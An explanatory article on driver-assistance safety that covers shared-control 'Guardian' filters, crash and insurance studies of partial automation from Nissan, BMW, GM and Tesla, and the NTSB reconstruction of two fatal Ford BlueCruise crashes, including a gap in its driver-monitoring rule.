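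The car covers the distance between +1 and full braking in little more than a tenth of a second. Choosing the closest safe input is therefore not enough to produce the smooth blend Pratt described, and in this example works much like a late emergency brake.

The MIT controller softens the change with Jₜ, which starts to pull the car towards a better trajectory before any limit binds. Another method is a control barrier function, which restricts how quickly the car may use up its safety margin. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built a filter of this kind at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute. It chooses the input u closest to the driver's that satisfies

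Q(x, u) ≥ γ V(x)

Here x is the current state of the car. V(x) is the smallest margin the car will reach if it is driven as safely as possible from now on. Q(x, u) is the same margin if the car first applies the input u for one step. The designer chooses γ, which must be at least 0 and less than 1. In the one-lane example, V is the gap minus the stopping distance. Setting γ to 0 gives the rule above, under which the car may use up all its spare distance in one step. If γ is 0.9, the car may use up only a tenth of that distance in one step.

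| Gap to the stopped car | Acceleration allowed, γ = 0 | Acceleration allowed, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | +1 (unchanged) | +1 (unchanged) |
| 45 m | +1 (unchanged) | 0 |
| 40 m | +1 (unchanged) | −2.0 |
| 35 m | +1 (unchanged) | −4.0 |
| 30 m | +1 (unchanged) | −6.0 |
| 27 m | 0 | −7.2 |
| 26 m | −4.0 | −7.6 |
| 25 m | −8.0 | −8.0 |

Each row assumes the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second at that gap. In a real approach, the γ = 0.9 filter would already have slowed the car.

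The gradual version starts to act at about 47.6 metres, or 2.4 seconds before impact. Blending makes each intervention gentler by starting it earlier, so, like early emergency braking, it will slow some drivers who were about to change lanes. A filter that can also steer could wait longer, because it could use the empty lane to avoid the crash. This is a good reason to give the software control of the steering as well as the brakes.

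### Tests in simulators and on a closed track

Schwarting and colleagues tested their controller with a person using a real steering wheel and pedals in simulated traffic. In 100 randomly generated scenarios, mostly involving a left turn across traffic, the driver deliberately made inputs that would have caused crashes, but the car never collided. *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, by Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, describes an earlier set of 50 scenarios in which the system also prevented every crash and caused none of its own.

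They also measured how far the software departed from the driver's commands, on a scale where 100 percent would mean swinging both the steering and the pedals from one extreme to the other. For an aggressive driver who tried to pull out into passing traffic and to ram the car ahead, the departure averaged 23 percent and peaked at 71 percent. For a calm driver in the same scenario, it averaged 3 percent and peaked at 16 percent. In these two examples, at least, the software interfered little with a competent driver.

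The guarantee of safety in these papers holds only if the software finds a solution, knows where the road and the obstacles are, and predicts other traffic well enough. The simulator supplied that information, but a real car has to get it from its sensors. The guarantee also lasts only as long as the plan, so a car could be safe for nine seconds and then have no safe path. With the more realistic tyre model, the solver sometimes found no solution in moving traffic, and the team used that model only around fixed obstacles.

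MIT put a simpler version in a real car. In *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform*, Naser, Dorhout and colleagues converted a 2015 Toyota Prius so that a computer could read the driver's inputs and replace them. On a closed track, the car took over when the driver exceeded a calculated safe speed or steered too far from the recommended path, and returned control once it was back within those limits.

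The system switched control between the driver and the car rather than blending their inputs. In the speed test that Naser and colleagues plotted, the car stayed below about 13 km/h, and control switched often enough that the team planned a filter to reduce takeovers. The team left studies with ordinary drivers for later.

Other groups have tested how people react to sharing control, though only in simulators. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, tried a simple form of the closest-safe-input rule. Their software generates thousands of possible inputs, predicts where each would lead if the driver held it, discards the unsafe ones and applies the remaining input closest to the driver's. Twenty people used it to control a simulated race car and a simulated balancing robot. Their only task was to avoid unsafe areas.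 The software made both systems safer, and participants were generally satisfied and seldom frustrated.

In the largest driver study, Oh and colleagues recruited 83 people, most without racing experience, to drive a virtual BMW racing car around Silverstone with one opponent to overtake. Of these, 29 had the gradual filter, 25 had no assistance, and 29 had a last-resort filter, which does nothing until the safety margin reaches zero and then overrides the driver's input completely. Both filters used the same learned estimate of the margin, so they differed only in how they intervened.

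Drivers with the gradual filter almost never left the track or hit the other car. They had significantly fewer of these failures combined than unassisted drivers, but the difference in collisions alone was not significant. The two filters were about equally safe, but the gradual group reported more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than the last-resort group.

Oh and colleagues conclude that the gradual filter doesn't compromise the driver's sense of control compared with having no filter. That conclusion is a bit strong, because unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, and with groups this small, a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be real.

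The gradual filter changed the driver's input for 30.3 percent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-resort filter, but its average change was smaller (0.184 against 0.305, on controls that each run from −1 to 1). These results show the trade-off in the table above with real drivers. The gradual filter was helping to drive for almost a third of the time, which is a lot for a backstop. Many of these drivers were novices going at racing speed, so the figure on ordinary roads would presumably be far lower. But if a Guardian stepped in gradually enough and its driver were poor enough, it would start to resemble a joint primary.

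### Working out what the driver means to do

A car approaching a junction with its wheels straight may be about to stop, turn or carry on. Whether it is in danger depends on what it does next, which the current position of the steering and pedals may not show.

Many shared-control systems assume that the driver's current command will continue, or consider only one likely path. Huang, McGill and colleagues (2020) argue in *CARPAL* that neither approach is good enough for turns and merges. Schwarting and colleagues would reply that the software replans so often that it doesn't need to predict the driver. That seems right for dangers in the next second, but less so if the software has to decide now whether to slow for a junction three seconds away.

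CARPAL, a system from the Toyota Research Institute and MIT, predicts a range of paths the driver might take in the next few seconds. It scores each path on its distance from obstacles and how well it fits what the driver seems to intend. It also scores some backup paths of its own. It takes over only if the driver's paths score worse on average than the backups and the scores are fairly certain.

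In tests on recorded city driving, to which the team added dangerous situations, CARPAL was better than the alternatives at catching them and at leaving safe drivers alone. No driver was present to react, so the tests measure the quality of its decisions, not what would have happened next. The second condition also keeps the software out of situations it has trouble interpreting, and drivers probably need help in some of those too.

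Watching the driver's eyes might help. In the early Guardian trials that MIT Technology Review covered, cameras followed the driver's head and gaze while other sensors watched the road. The software had to estimate whether the driver had noticed a hazard, for instance during a left turn across traffic. At that stage it didn't act on the estimate.

### Drivers who push back, and drivers who lean on it

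A self-driving car can easily let the human take over by switching the automation off when the driver pushes a pedal or turns the wheel. MIT's Prius did this in its self-driving mode. The method fails in parallel autonomy because the driver is using the pedals and wheel all the time. Naser and colleagues therefore used two buttons, one handled by software and one that cuts the power to the computer's interface, but a driver who disagrees with a swerve is unlikely to find a button in time.

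The driver may also be right. Schwarting and colleagues treat the edge of the road as a limit that the car must not cross. A driver who heads for a grass verge to escape an oncoming lorry is breaking that limit, and the software would steer back towards the road. If the lorry blocks the road as well, no plan meets all the conditions and the solver has no answer to give. The team left such failures for future work. (When an automatic override becomes a hazard is the subject of a later section.)

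Other drivers may come to depend on the help. Naser and colleagues argued that a system that is unsure can do nothing, so the car should be no worse off than with the human alone. This is the best argument for making the software the backup, but it assumes that the human drives just as carefully with the system on. Someone who expects the system to step in may take corners faster or look away for longer. If the system then does nothing, the car is worse off than if it had never had the system.

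Oh and colleagues tested for this risk with five minutes of unassisted driving after the ten assisted ones. A session that short is weak evidence about habits that form over months. They warn that long exposure to the filter could make drivers over-reliant and slow their learning. They suggest adding a layer that coaches the driver before an intervention becomes necessary, without touching the controls.

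Smooth intervention may make drivers more dependent on the car, because people who don't notice the help can't learn from it. Schwarting and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers accepted a surprising amount of intervention as long as they got where they wanted to go, and may not have perceived it as intervention.

### How the driver learns what the car will do

Eustice suggested that the car could explain to the driver why it had intervened, and could tell the driver about near misses in which it hadn't. This might also help with drivers' dependence on the system, because they would find out how often they had needed rescuing.

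Toyota gave one of its research cars a common set of screen displays, coloured lights and sounds for Guardian and Chauffeur, to tell the driver what either system was doing when it intervened. It also experimented with showing the driver everything the car's sensors had detected.

Oh and colleagues used arrows on the screen. A horizontal arrow shows that the software is steering further left or right than the driver, a vertical one shows a change to the throttle or brakes, and a longer arrow means a larger correction. Drivers with either filter saw the arrows, so the study can't say whether they helped. They weren't enough to make the last-resort filter feel predictable. Its drivers rated the assistance as significantly less predictable than the unassisted group did, although the unassisted group was rating an assistant that didn't exist. (Everyone had been told that they might receive help.)

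An arrow also shows a correction only after it has begun. In an emergency that lasts a second or two, the driver has little time to read it and would need to know beforehand roughly what the car will do. Drivers can learn this from a feature that acts often. But if Guardian works as Toyota intends, most drivers will seldom feel it do anything dramatic, so its first sudden swerve or burst of acceleration may startle them.

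### What Toyota has built so far

Pratt promised in January 2019 that Toyota would build Guardian and offer it to other carmakers. Toyota has since introduced a milder feature, Proactive Driving Assist, in many of its ordinary cars. It brakes or steers gently near pedestrians, cyclists and parked vehicles before an emergency develops, which resembles Guardian's nudging at the edge of the envelope. It doesn't swerve or accelerate to avoid a crash, as the cars in the 2019 demonstrations did.

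Toyota does not appear to have sold a car with the full blended system, and there are no crash data for one. The evidence for Guardian comes from staged demonstrations, low-speed track tests of a simpler controller, and simulator studies. The most recent simulator study with a Toyota connection is the 2025 racing study. The crash reductions measured for AEB don't show how well Guardian would work, because a full Guardian would act earlier and in more ways. That could prevent more crashes, but it would also give the system more chances to intervene wrongly.

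## Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Partial automation has been on sale for about a decade, so unlike Guardian, it has a record in police reports and insurance claims. Tesla reports a large benefit from its own systems. Researchers studying Nissan, BMW and General Motors cars have found no convincing evidence of a benefit. They also haven't found that partial automation makes crashes more common.

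There were good reasons to expect partial automation to prevent crashes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which drivers using adaptive cruise control (ACC) kept longer gaps, tailgated less and changed lanes less often. Lane centering should also keep a car from drifting. But partial automation uses much the same sensors as the emergency features, so it may miss the same hazards.

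In the Nissan, BMW and GM studies, every car with partial automation also had AEB, so the studies measure what partial automation adds to AEB. A crash that either feature would have prevented counts toward AEB's effect. Measuring the added effect is right for someone deciding whether to pay for partial automation on a car that already has AEB, but it doesn't show how partial automation would perform by itself.

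### Insurance claims for Nissans and BMWs

HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) was the first attempt to isolate the effect of partial automation on crashes. It compared model year 2017 and 2018 Nissan Rogues with and without ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, and adjusted for the cars' other features. Cars with ProPILOT had 12 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 1 percent fewer for damage to the policyholder's own car. Injury claims were 28 to 43 percent lower, depending on the type of cover. HLDI called this early evidence that the system was preventing crashes.

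A 43 percent drop in injury claims is hard to believe for a feature that had almost no effect on damage to the car itself. ProPILOT cars made up 2 percent of the data, just under 9,000 insured vehicle years, and only one of the five results was statistically significant. At an assumed rate of three property-damage claims per hundred cars a year, these cars would have had about 270 such claims, and chance alone could easily have moved that number by 12 percent in either direction. Insurance-Canada.ca (2020) quotes HLDI's Matt Moore as saying that the study was too small to give much confidence in the numbers.

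HLDI also had trouble explaining the result. Lane departure features hadn't consistently reduced claims in its earlier work, so it expected little benefit from lane centering. On the Rogue, ACC without lane centering was associated with slightly more claims, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. HLDI suggested that drivers might use ACC more often when the car also steers.

When HLDI repeated the analysis in 2021 and included the 2019 model year, the apparent benefit disappeared. Rogues with AEB and forward collision warning had 8 percent fewer property-damage claims than those without. Neither ACC nor ProPILOT reduced claims further.

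BMW sold its features in packages, each adding to the one before. These are the changes in claims that HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) reports, relative to cars with none of the features:

| BMW package | Damage to other people's property | Damage to own car | Injuries to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and AEB | −12.8% | −7.0% | −18.9% |
| The same plus ACC | −24.7% | −6.7% | −25.9% |
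| The same plus lane centering | −25.0% | −8.6% | −31.0% |

Lane centering made almost no difference to property-damage claims. Injury claims were somewhat lower with it, but the difference between the last two packages wasn't statistically significant. The top package also included a warning about traffic crossing in front of the car, so lane centering might not be the cause of even that small difference.

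ACC, which is half of partial automation, seems to have done much better. Property-damage claims fell nearly twice as much on cars that had it. Cicchino wanted to see whether the same pattern appeared in rear-end crashes, but while looking into BMW's systems she found that cars with ACC also had better emergency braking. Their AEB used both radar and a camera, while AEB on the other cars used a single sensor. On some models, the single-sensor version worked only up to 35 mph, while the two-sensor version worked at any speed.

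The extra 12 percentage points could therefore come from the cruise control, the better AEB or both. Cicchino dropped the rear-end analysis for BMWs because the two effects couldn't be separated in the data. Someone who didn't know about the sensors could easily have credited the cruise control with preventing crashes that the AEB prevented.

### Looking only where the system should help

Insurance claims are an imprecise way to measure whether partial automation prevents crashes. Drivers mostly use it on fast roads without junctions, and a real benefit there could be hard to detect among all the claims from car parks.

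Cicchino therefore studied the same Nissan and BMW models again, using police reports from 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She counted only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent: running into the vehicle ahead, and leaving the lane unintentionally, either by running off the road or by sideswiping a vehicle going the same way. She looked first at limited-access roads, such as interstates and freeways.

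Cicchino also had a direct measure of how far the cars had travelled, so she didn't need a control crash like the one in the PARTS studies of AEB. The vehicle-history company CARFAX collects odometer readings when cars are inspected, serviced or resold. HLDI used these readings to calculate average miles per day, then multiplied by the number of days the cars were insured. Cicchino divided crashes by miles and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

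Rogues with AEB hit the vehicle in front on motorways about half as often as Rogues without it, a reduction similar to those found in other studies. Rogues with ProPILOT had 26 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile than cars with AEB alone (rate ratio 0.74, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00), a result on the borderline of statistical significance.

Cicchino also repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation on such roads, and below 37 mph ProPILOT's lane centering works only when there is a vehicle ahead to follow. If ProPILOT was preventing the crashes, its advantage should have mostly disappeared on these roads.

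| Rogues with ProPILOT compared with Rogues that had only the emergency features | Rate ratio on motorways | Rate ratio on slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Leaving the lane unintentionally | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

The advantage was larger on slow roads, at 43 percent fewer rear-end crashes. The system is mostly switched off there, so something else about these cars or their owners must have been reducing crashes, presumably on motorways too.

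Better headlights are one possible reason that cars with ProPILOT had fewer lane-departure crashes. Rogues from these model years came with headlights that IIHS rated either poor or acceptable, and Cicchino learned from Nissan's marketing materials that cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the acceptable ones. On motorways in the dark, ProPILOT cars had 43 percent fewer lane-departure crashes than cars with lane departure prevention alone, a bigger gap than in daylight.

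Headlights probably explain only part of the difference. According to IIHS (2024), acceptable headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent compared with poor ones, much less than 43 percent. They also shouldn't matter much for rear-end crashes, because the vehicle ahead has its own lights. ProPILOT was optional, and the people who paid for it may have been more careful drivers.

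### How much the slow-road check can show

Dividing 0.74 by 0.57 gives 1.30, which would mean that ProPILOT increased rear-end crashes on motorways by 30 percent. This assumes that the 0.57 on slow roads reflects everything about these cars and drivers except ProPILOT.

The data can't support that conclusion. If the two estimates are independent, the 95 percent interval around 1.30 runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.0, which includes 1.0, meaning no effect. The calculation also assumes that both groups of owners split their driving between fast and slow roads in the same proportions. Cicchino had each group's total miles but not its miles on each type of road, and people who buy a motorway feature may well drive more on motorways.

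Suppose, using invented numbers, that ProPILOT owners did 40 percent of their driving on motorways and the other owners did 30 percent. Over the same total mileage, ProPILOT cars would drive a third more miles on motorways and a seventh fewer elsewhere. Correcting for this would change the 1.30 to 0.83, so the same crash counts would suggest that ProPILOT prevented about 17 percent of rear-end crashes on motorways.

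A modest difference in where people drive is therefore enough to make an apparent harm look like a benefit. The slow-road check removes the reason for crediting ProPILOT with the 26 percent, but ProPILOT could still have an effect.

BMWs with partial automation had 11 percent fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval ran from 32 percent fewer to 17 percent more. There were no significant differences on slow roads, or on motorways in either daylight or darkness.

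IIHS's president, David Harkey, responded to these studies by calling partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a reasonable description of the evidence so far, but it also makes partial automation sound harmless, which crash studies this small can't establish.

### Lane centering in the PARTS data

PARTS had far more crashes to work with. Besides the modest benefit from lane departure warning and prevention, it estimated the reduction in road-departure crashes for cars that had lane centering as well, again relative to cars with none of these features:

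| Severity | Warning and prevention | Warning, prevention and lane centering |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) |
| Moderate or worse injury | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) |
| Serious or fatal injury | No significant effect | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

The estimate with lane centering is slightly worse in the first row and slightly better in the second, and the intervals overlap almost completely. PARTS describes the full set of features as giving the greatest and most consistent reduction, mainly because it was the only combination with a significant result in all three rows. This is weak evidence that lane centering helps, because one estimate can be statistically significant while a similar one just misses the threshold, and the bottom row is based on only 836 crashes of cars with lane centering.

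As with lane departure prevention, the estimates depend on how much drivers use the feature. If they use lane centering mainly on motorways, it could not have prevented most of these crashes. The PARTS result is good evidence that selling cars with lane centering hasn't produced a large drop in road departures, but much weaker evidence of how well lane centering works when it is on.

### What GM could learn from Super Cruise

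General Motors can get closer to answering that question, because its cars transmit data about when drivers use Super Cruise, its hands-free partial automation system. The system works only on roads that GM has mapped and approved, and a camera checks that the driver is facing the road.

In *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) examined whether Super Cruise affected crashes. GM paid for the study, and some of its employees co-wrote it. The team compared Cadillacs with Super Cruise to Cadillacs that had the same emergency features but no Super Cruise. This comparison avoids the problem with the BMWs. They used police reports from 12 states and counted only crashes on roads where Super Cruise could operate.

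There was very little data. Of 276 relevant or control crashes, only 18 involved a car with Super Cruise. Eight of those 18 were of a type the system might plausibly affect, and Super Cruise had been on around the time of one of the eight. Drivers used the system for about 18 percent of their miles on these roads, so if it had no effect on crashes, we would expect it to have been on in one or two of the eight.

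A test on eight crashes was almost certain to be inconclusive. Even if Super Cruise had no effect, there would be a 20 percent chance (0.82 to the power of 8) that none of the eight crashes happened while it was on, so a perfect record wouldn't have been statistically significant either. The other analyses compared cars with and without the system, whether or not it was on, and also found no significant difference. Leslie and colleagues say these results don't definitively show that the system has no effect. These GM researchers also describe Super Cruise as a convenience system, the same term IIHS uses.

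Because crashes are so rare, researchers also study near misses and other signs of risk. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues followed 5,829 Super Cruise vehicles from model year 2021 for ten months (*Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*). Drivers covered 2.8 million miles with the system on. In mostly free-flowing traffic, hard braking was 37 percent less frequent with Super Cruise on than when the same vehicles covered the same stretches of road with it off, and in more congested traffic it was 22 percent less frequent. Drivers also changed lanes 54 to 75 percent less often with the system on.

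This is probably the best independent reason to think that partial automation could make driving calmer, although here too some of the team worked for GM. But drivers chose when to switch it on, and they preferred easy conditions: flowing traffic, dry weather and roads outside cities. LeBlanc and colleagues partly corrected for this by matching trips by vehicle, road and time of day, but they couldn't match on everything a driver sees. A driver who notices trouble ahead may turn the system off before braking hard, and the braking would probably count as manual driving.

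None of the vehicles sent an automatic crash notification while Super Cruise was on, but 2.8 million miles is a short distance for crash research. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) cites a US study of about 3,500 people driving their own cars, in which airbags went off about 29 times per 100 million motorway miles. At that rate, 2.8 million miles of ordinary driving would produce an average of 0.8 airbag crashes, and none about 45 percent of the time.

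### Tesla's claims

Tesla has data from far more miles than GM and claims a far larger benefit. Its quarterly reports between 2018 and early 2021 listed the average distance between crashes with Autopilot on, with only active safety features such as AEB on, and with neither. Cars using Autopilot crashed 43 percent less often per mile than cars using only the active safety features.

Most of that gap comes from the roads where people use Autopilot. Goodall used data from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers did 93 percent of their Autopilot miles, but 30 percent of their other miles, on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as motorways. In the recordings of people driving their own cars, the more serious crashes happened 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on motorways.

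These numbers are enough to work out what Tesla's reports would look like if Autopilot made no difference. Call the crash rate on motorways f, so that the rate on other roads is 2.01f. The expected rates are then:

- With Autopilot: 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 1.07f
- Without Autopilot: 0.30f + 0.70 × 2.01f = 1.71f

Goodall found that correcting for road type shrank Autopilot's 43 percent advantage in crash rate to 10 percent. Road type alone would make the crash rate 37 percent lower with Autopilot, even if Autopilot prevented no crashes. In two of the 11 quarters, the corrected crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

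The 10 percent is not a good estimate of Autopilot's effect either. The MIT cars drove mostly around Boston, and not every road with a 55 mph limit is a motorway. More importantly, the correction accounts only for road type. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a motorway, both of which are riskier than staying in lane, and they may use it less in bad weather. Correcting for these differences would probably shrink the 10 percent further, and could reverse it.

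Tesla later changed its categories, which made the gap look larger. In January 2023 it replaced the two non-Autopilot groups with one, "not using Autopilot technology", and revised its past figures. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the old and new figures for the same 11 quarters. The old rates without Autopilot averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 69.7 without them. The new combined rate was 71.3, higher than either.

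A combined rate should fall between the two, and in this case close to the lower one, because Teslas turn AEB on by default at the start of every drive. In an earlier survey of several makes, 93 percent of front crash prevention systems were switched on. Tesla said it had removed some duplicate and invalid records, which could account for part of the difference. Goodall considered other explanations but couldn't settle on one. The difference raises Autopilot's advantage in these quarters from 43 to 62 percent, before any correction for road type.

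EVMagz reports that Tesla recorded one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. Tesla now puts more emphasis on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets and junctions but is still Level 2. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, an eightfold difference.

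Much of that difference is not due to FSD. Tesla reports one major collision per 2.18 million miles when people drive its cars manually with active safety features on (Teslarati, 2026). So manually driven Teslas already go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average American car. Newer cars, older and wealthier owners, and AEB could all contribute, as could differences in how Tesla and the government count collisions. Tesla calculates the national average from federal data on miles travelled and vehicles in collisions, but gets the figures for its own cars from the cars themselves. Teslas on FSD go 2.4 times as far between major collisions as manually driven Teslas, which is 59 percent fewer major collisions per mile.

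Goodall's correction can't simply be applied to that 59 percent, because people use FSD on many kinds of road. Tesla has also published comparisons by type of road in *Article 39*, a page supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions. The company reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, across all classes of road. AEB also activated 74 to 84 percent less often, which suggests that the cars got into fewer emergencies.

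This is the strongest evidence that any form of partial automation prevents crashes. It compares Teslas with Teslas, it covers nearly two billion miles driven in 2025, and road type can't explain much of the difference. FSD is a much more capable system than the ProPILOT that Nissan sold in 2018, so it could have a benefit even if ProPILOT had none.

But Tesla is judging its own product here, and drivers still choose when to use it. They can take over whenever the situation looks difficult, and a crash soon afterwards may be counted as a manual-driving crash. In a letter about Tesla's data, the Office of Senator Markey points out that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. NHTSA's crash-reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD makes a mistake and the driver takes over and tries to recover for six seconds before crashing, Tesla counts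 the crash as manual.

The letter also criticises Tesla for relying on data that the cars send automatically, since a crash can damage the equipment that sends it. This is a serious problem for the comparison with the national average, but less so for the comparison between FSD and manual driving, because a badly damaged Tesla will fail to send the data in either case.

An outside researcher would need crash counts and mileage for both kinds of driving, broken down by road, weather and driver, and a record of the half minute before each crash. Some of the groundwork exists for driverless cars. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, used public data from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to calculate separate crash rates for motorways and other streets, by type and severity of crash. Comparable rates are needed for Tesla's supervised systems, but they are harder to calculate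 because control passes back and forth between driver and software during a trip.

### How large an effect could these studies miss?

All these studies except Tesla's would miss a moderate effect in either direction. One reason is that many drivers leave partial automation off. In one field study that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's system for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. In LeBlanc and colleagues' study, drivers never used Super Cruise in 28 percent of the vehicles.

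Suppose a system prevents a third of the relevant crashes while it is on, and drivers use it for 20 percent of their motorway miles. Cars with the system would have about 7 percent fewer of those crashes on motorways. The BMW estimate, whose interval runs from 32 percent fewer crashes to 17 percent more, is too imprecise to detect a change that small. It is also too imprecise to detect the 7 percent increase that would result if the system made those crashes a third more likely while it was on.

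The Nissan and BMW systems are also old, dating from model years 2013 to 2019, and they required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Newer systems may steer and brake better, but they may also give drivers more reason to stop paying attention.

Even a very good partial automation system for motorways could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, interstates carried 26 percent of the miles driven in the United States but had 10 percent of the crashes. Cicchino reports that rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up 6 percent of police-reported crashes. If drivers used partial automation half the time on those roads, it could prevent at most 3 percent of all crashes, and automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention would already have stopped some of those.

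This limit doesn't apply to FSD, which people use on every kind of road. It also concerns the number of crashes, and the share of deaths could be different because motorway crashes happen at high speed. But it helps explain why AEB has the better record. AEB is on by default in almost all driving, including city traffic, where rear-end crashes are common, while partial automation can prevent crashes only in the fraction of driving that was already safest per mile.

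None of the studies of Nissan, BMW or GM cars found a significant increase in crashes, so they provide no evidence that partial automation is harmful overall. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation can't show whether it is, because the investigation covers only crashes. A net effect near zero could mean that partial automation changes very little, or that it prevents some crashes by keeping the car in its lane and at a safe distance, but causes a similar number by giving drivers a reason to look away.

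## What happens when driver and emergency brake both fail behind partial automation?

A car with partial automation usually has two backstops, the supervising driver and automatic emergency braking (AEB). Hands-free systems such as Ford's BlueCruise add driver monitoring, which uses a camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. In early 2024, all three failed in two Ford Mustang Mach-E crashes eight days apart, and three people died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from data the cars recorded. The reconstructions show how a single crash gets past every protection in a car, which crash rates can't show.

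### Two crashes in eight days

On 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Investigators never found out why, although its driver had roughly four times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. A Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit the Honda from behind and killed him. The Ford's driver showed no signs of intoxication and had driven the car nearly 12,000 miles since buying it new. He was following directions to a charging station and told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

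In the early hours of 3 March, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had parked behind it to help. Another Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the Elantra and killed the drivers of the Prius and the Elantra. The Mach-E's driver was drunk, and the NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre. The legal limit is 0.08. She was probably also using a phone.

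| | San Antonio, 9:48 p.m. | Philadelphia, 3:16 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in a work zone) |
| Lighting | Street lights covering all lanes | Little direct light at the crash site |
| Time the stopped car was in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, less if traffic blocked the view |
| Last distraction alert | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
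| Recorded gaze, last 5 seconds | Navigation screen for 4 seconds, road for 1 | Windshield throughout |
| Monitoring system's verdict | Attentive | Attentive |
| Forward collision warning | No record | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |
| AEB | Switched on, never requested braking | Switched on, never requested braking |
| Evasive braking or steering, by driver or software | None | None |

The Philadelphia car also recorded what its radar and camera detected. The same module in the San Antonio car stored nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost electrical power, but its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. The sensor evidence therefore comes mostly from Philadelphia.

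### Why the driving software didn't slow down

Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at motorway speeds because its sensors can produce false detections. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph, and NHTSA at 62. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it moving. Both Fords were above the threshold, so the cruise control carried on as Ford had designed it to.

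At such speeds, BlueCruise therefore relies entirely on the supervising human to avoid stopped cars. The owner's manual doesn't mention this limitation and contains only a general warning that the cruise control is not a system for avoiding crashes.

### Why the drivers didn't take over

In San Antonio, the driver's gaze in the last five seconds went back and forth between the navigation screen and the road:

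- screen, 1.4 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- screen, 1.6 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- screen, 1.0 seconds
- road, 0.2 seconds

The driver never looked at the screen for more than two seconds at a time, the maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car displays, but he looked at the road too little in between. At night, the main sign that a car ahead has stopped is that it appears to grow larger, which is hard to notice in a glance of 0.4 seconds.

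He also had no reason to expect a stopped car on a nearly empty motorway. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people briefly viewed road scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed 57 percent of the sudden, obvious hazards. A driver supervising partial automation is in much the same position, because the software handles nearly everything and dangerous moments are rare.

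The NTSB attributes both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation. In the San Antonio crash this is plausible but hard to prove, since people also look at navigation screens when driving manually. Still, someone steering by hand at 75 mph would find it difficult to look away for four seconds out of five because the car would start to drift, whereas BlueCruise kept it in its lane.

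The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence against partial automation because drunk drivers also cause fatal crashes in cars without it. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver. Automation might encourage some people to drive drunk when they otherwise wouldn't. *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (Funk, 2026) quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that people obviously buy the technology to get home drunk. The investigation does not show whether this driver had that in mind.

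### Why the monitoring system was satisfied

BlueCruise's monitoring camera sits on the steering column and tracks the driver's eyes and head. The software sorts gaze into zones and treats the driver as attentive only when they look at the windshield zone. The driver gets an alert after looking elsewhere for five continuous seconds. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

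The weak point is that any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally restarts the five-second count. Taken literally, this rule would let a driver look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat the cycle indefinitely without getting an alert, spending 96 percent of the time not watching the road. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres during each look away.

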